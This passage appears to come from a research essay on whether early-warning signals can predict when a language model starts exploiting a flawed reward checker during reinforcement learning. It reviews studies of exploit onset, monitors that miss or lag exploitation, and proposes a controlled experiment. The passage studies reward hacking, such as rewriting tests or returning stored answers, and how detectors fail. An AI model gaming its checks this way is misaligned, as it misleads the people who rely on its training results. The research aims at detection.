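Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected a much larger set of 325 runs, covering 33 combinations of model and training settings. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses contained an exploit. The exploit rate before training did not determine when onset occurred, and a model that exploited more at the start could take longer to reach it. For the same starting model, onset also varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem.

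Sampling more responses per problem could bring the onset forward, which Deng and colleagues attribute to faster discovery of rare exploits. That is plausible, but under GRPO, more responses also make rare exploits grow faster. If one response in a group of $G$ exploits the proxy and all the others fail, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, which the update averages over the group. Going from 16 to 64 responses makes a rare exploit about four times as likely to appear and roughly halves its effect when it does, so the average push towards the exploit roughly doubles. An earlier onset therefore does not show that exploitation had been delayed because the model had not yet sampled an exploit.

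When training moved from easy problems to hard ones, exploitation took over earlier than with many of the other problem orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct solutions became rarer towards the end and so competed less with the exploits. This order comes closer to a slowly changing condition than Wu and Tang's caps do, because the condition changed during training, as in the drifting-advantage model. However, the problems themselves changed too.

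Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that predicts the onset before a run begins. It tracks the probabilities of correct, exploiting and other responses for every problem, and learns from earlier runs how each batch of responses changes those probabilities. After fitting it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, they simulated eight training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. By comparison, using five real runs of a set-up to predict the median of five others gave an average error of 23.5%.

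Both errors were zero for one set-up, probably because its runs never reached the onset threshold. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset in such cases. Without that set-up, the errors average 12.9% and 26.9%.

A warning computed during training should be judged against this kind of forecast, which is available before training starts. The simulator predicts a range of onsets for a set-up, but it cannot identify which of ten otherwise identical runs will start exploiting the proxy first. An early-warning signal that identified that run could be valuable.

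### Could honest behaviour have a tipping point?

None of these experiments shows whether honest behaviour was a stable state that lost its stability. A result from Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, shows how it could be one. They consider a model that earns a reward of 1 whenever an automatic checker accepts its response. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are exploits. In a version of training without random noise,

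$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\,(L + qB)$$

The term $L$ is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. The term $B$, which is never negative, measures how differently the weights must change to promote exploits rather than correct answers. Because $B$ is multiplied by $q$, exploits speed up their own growth as they become more common.

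Moya and colleagues stress that $L$ and $B$ change during training. If they are held fixed at, for example, $L = -0.02$ and $B = 0.2$, the right-hand side is zero when $q$ is 10%. A smaller share of exploits dies out, while a larger share grows until exploits take over, so honest behaviour and exploitation are both stable. If $L$ then rises slowly to −0.002, the threshold falls to 1% and a small share of exploits takes ten times as long to die out. This critical slowing down occurs before honest behaviour loses its stability, which happens when $L$ reaches zero. If $L$ is positive from the start, even a tiny share of exploits grows, so there is no stable honest state to lose.

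By the same equation, a model that is simply getting better at its task could show rising autocorrelation, which would be a false alarm. As the checker accepts more responses, $p(1-p)$ falls, from 0.25 when $p$ is 50% to about 0.05 when it is 95%. Recovery then takes about five times as long even if $L$ has not changed.

### Discovery and growth

A warning before the first exploit would need evidence that the model was about to produce something it had almost never produced. Most proposed detectors respond to exploits that are already spreading. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a typical example, uses a score that is high when a model can earn its reward with little reasoning. In runs with a loophole, the score rises sharply once the model begins to exploit it, at the same time as the reward rises. In comparison runs without exploitation, the score stays flat or falls.

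Wu and Tang found something similar inside their models, using a measure of shortcut-taking built from pairs of sentences unrelated to code. The measure closely tracked the exploit rate during training and stayed steady in runs where the models could not rewrite the tests. These comparison runs are a strength of the study, but the measure rose with exploitation rather than before it.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of exploitation without access to the planted bonus. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps over six runs. The agent compares early and late responses and then narrows down when the change began, so it needs records from after the onset. All six runs contained exploitation, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

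A simpler monitor, which judged the model's reasoning one step at a time, missed three of the six runs. In the self-praise run on instruction following, it raised an alarm at step 332, 146 steps before the onset. Wang and colleagues count this as an error because they were testing how well each method located the onset. As a warning, the alarm might have been the most useful result in the comparison, if the monitor could be shown to raise no alarms in runs without exploitation.

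*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, claims that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. It recommends watching for a sudden increase in the distance from the starting model, which is often a sign of reward hacking, and for a collapse in the spread of rewards. This spread falls before failure, whereas critical slowing down would make fluctuations grow. The claim also covers only failed runs, so inferring from it that a run with these signs will probably fail would be the prosecutor's fallacy.

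None of these methods can distinguish correct answers from exploits using rewards alone. Moya and colleagues compare two situations with the same model, training program and checker. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other some are exploits. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the training logs have the same probability distribution, and any alarm computed from them is equally likely to go off. Even a perfect measurement of critical slowing down could show only that behaviour was about to change, not whether the change would be for the worse.

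The proof allows every labelling of the accepted answers, including absurd ones. A person or language model that reads a program and sees stored answers has outside knowledge of what counts as a solution, so reading responses can work better than the theorem implies. Moya and colleagues recommend checking whether some of the accepted answers are correct and using the results to adjust training.

### The measurement that is missing

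Nobody appears to have published a test of whether variance or lag-1 autocorrelation rises before proxy exploitation begins. The studies above measure exploit rates, rewards, probe answers and internal activity, but not the speed of recovery from a disturbance.

The closest theoretical work is *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026), which models the average reward as a weight on a spring, pushed by random noise. The return rate depends partly on the strength of the KL penalty, and the variance is inversely proportional to the number of responses per problem. As with batch size in the bowl model, changing that number alters the variance without bringing any tipping point closer. The model assumes a single stable state, so it cannot describe a jump to a second one. To detect reward hacking, Ghosh and colleagues instead look for training rewards that keep rising when performance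 on separate tests does not.

Deng and colleagues recorded rewards and exploits at every step and plan to release the data, which would allow a simple first check. Someone could compare both signals in the runs that moved from easy problems to hard ones with those in the runs that used random order. A rise in only the first group would be encouraging, but it could also come from the changing mixture of problems.

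### A decisive test

A better experiment would deliberately create both routes to exploitation and include matching runs in which exploitation cannot increase the reward. The numbers below are for one possible design, which uses coding problems that the model already solves almost every time.

| Group | Exploit rate at the start | Correct programs accepted | Exploits accepted | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
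| Slow drift | 1% | Falls from 90% to 30% | 50% | 1,000 |
| Slow drift, blocked | 1% | Falls from 90% to 30% | None | 1,000 |
| Rare discovery | 1 in 50,000 | 50% | All | 400 |
| Rare discovery, blocked | 1 in 50,000 | 50% | None | 400 |

The experimenters could set the starting rates by briefly training the model on examples of the exploit, then check them by sampling. At the lower rate, about 20 in a million responses should contain the exploit. In the slow-drift group, the tests would reject a growing share of correct programs at random, so exploiting would become the better strategy at about step 667. At the lower starting rate, with 256 responses per step, the exploit would first appear after about 195 steps on average, and about 13% of the runs would end before it appeared.

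The blocked runs are needed because the drift itself changes the signals. When the acceptance rate for correct programs falls from 90% to 50%, the variance of an honest response's reward rises from 0.09 to 0.25. An alarm based on variance might therefore go off in both slow-drift groups, which would show that it was responding to the change in the tests rather than to a loss of stability.

Sixty seeds in each group would give 120 blocked runs. Sixty of these could be used to set the alarm thresholds and the other 60 to measure false alarms. If none of the second 60 raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate would be below 5% with 95% confidence. If each step took as much GPU time as it did for Deng and colleagues' smaller model, the whole experiment would take roughly 9,400 GPU-hours, about as many as they used for their own dataset.

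The experimenters should compute variance and autocorrelation from the log and measure the return rate directly at regular intervals, using the paired runs described earlier. They should also record the simplest competing signal, a count of exploits, and measure every lead time both to the first exploit that the model samples and to the step at which exploits reach 25% of responses. In the slow-drift groups, where exploits are present from the start, only the second measurement applies.

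If the lake mathematics applies here, the return rate should fall in the slow-drift group while exploits are still rare, and much less in the blocked runs. Repeating the drift at several speeds would show how slow it must be to give useful warning, since Pavithran and Sujith got less warning from faster ramps. In the rare-discovery group, no alarm should go off more often than its false-alarm rate before the first exploit appears. If one did, either the discovery model would be wrong or the log would contain a clue from the trained model's other behaviour.

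A return rate that fell as predicted would still be of little practical use if counting exploits gave an earlier warning. But researchers can count exploits only if they know what to count. They can measure total reward without knowing this, so it is the most important series to test.
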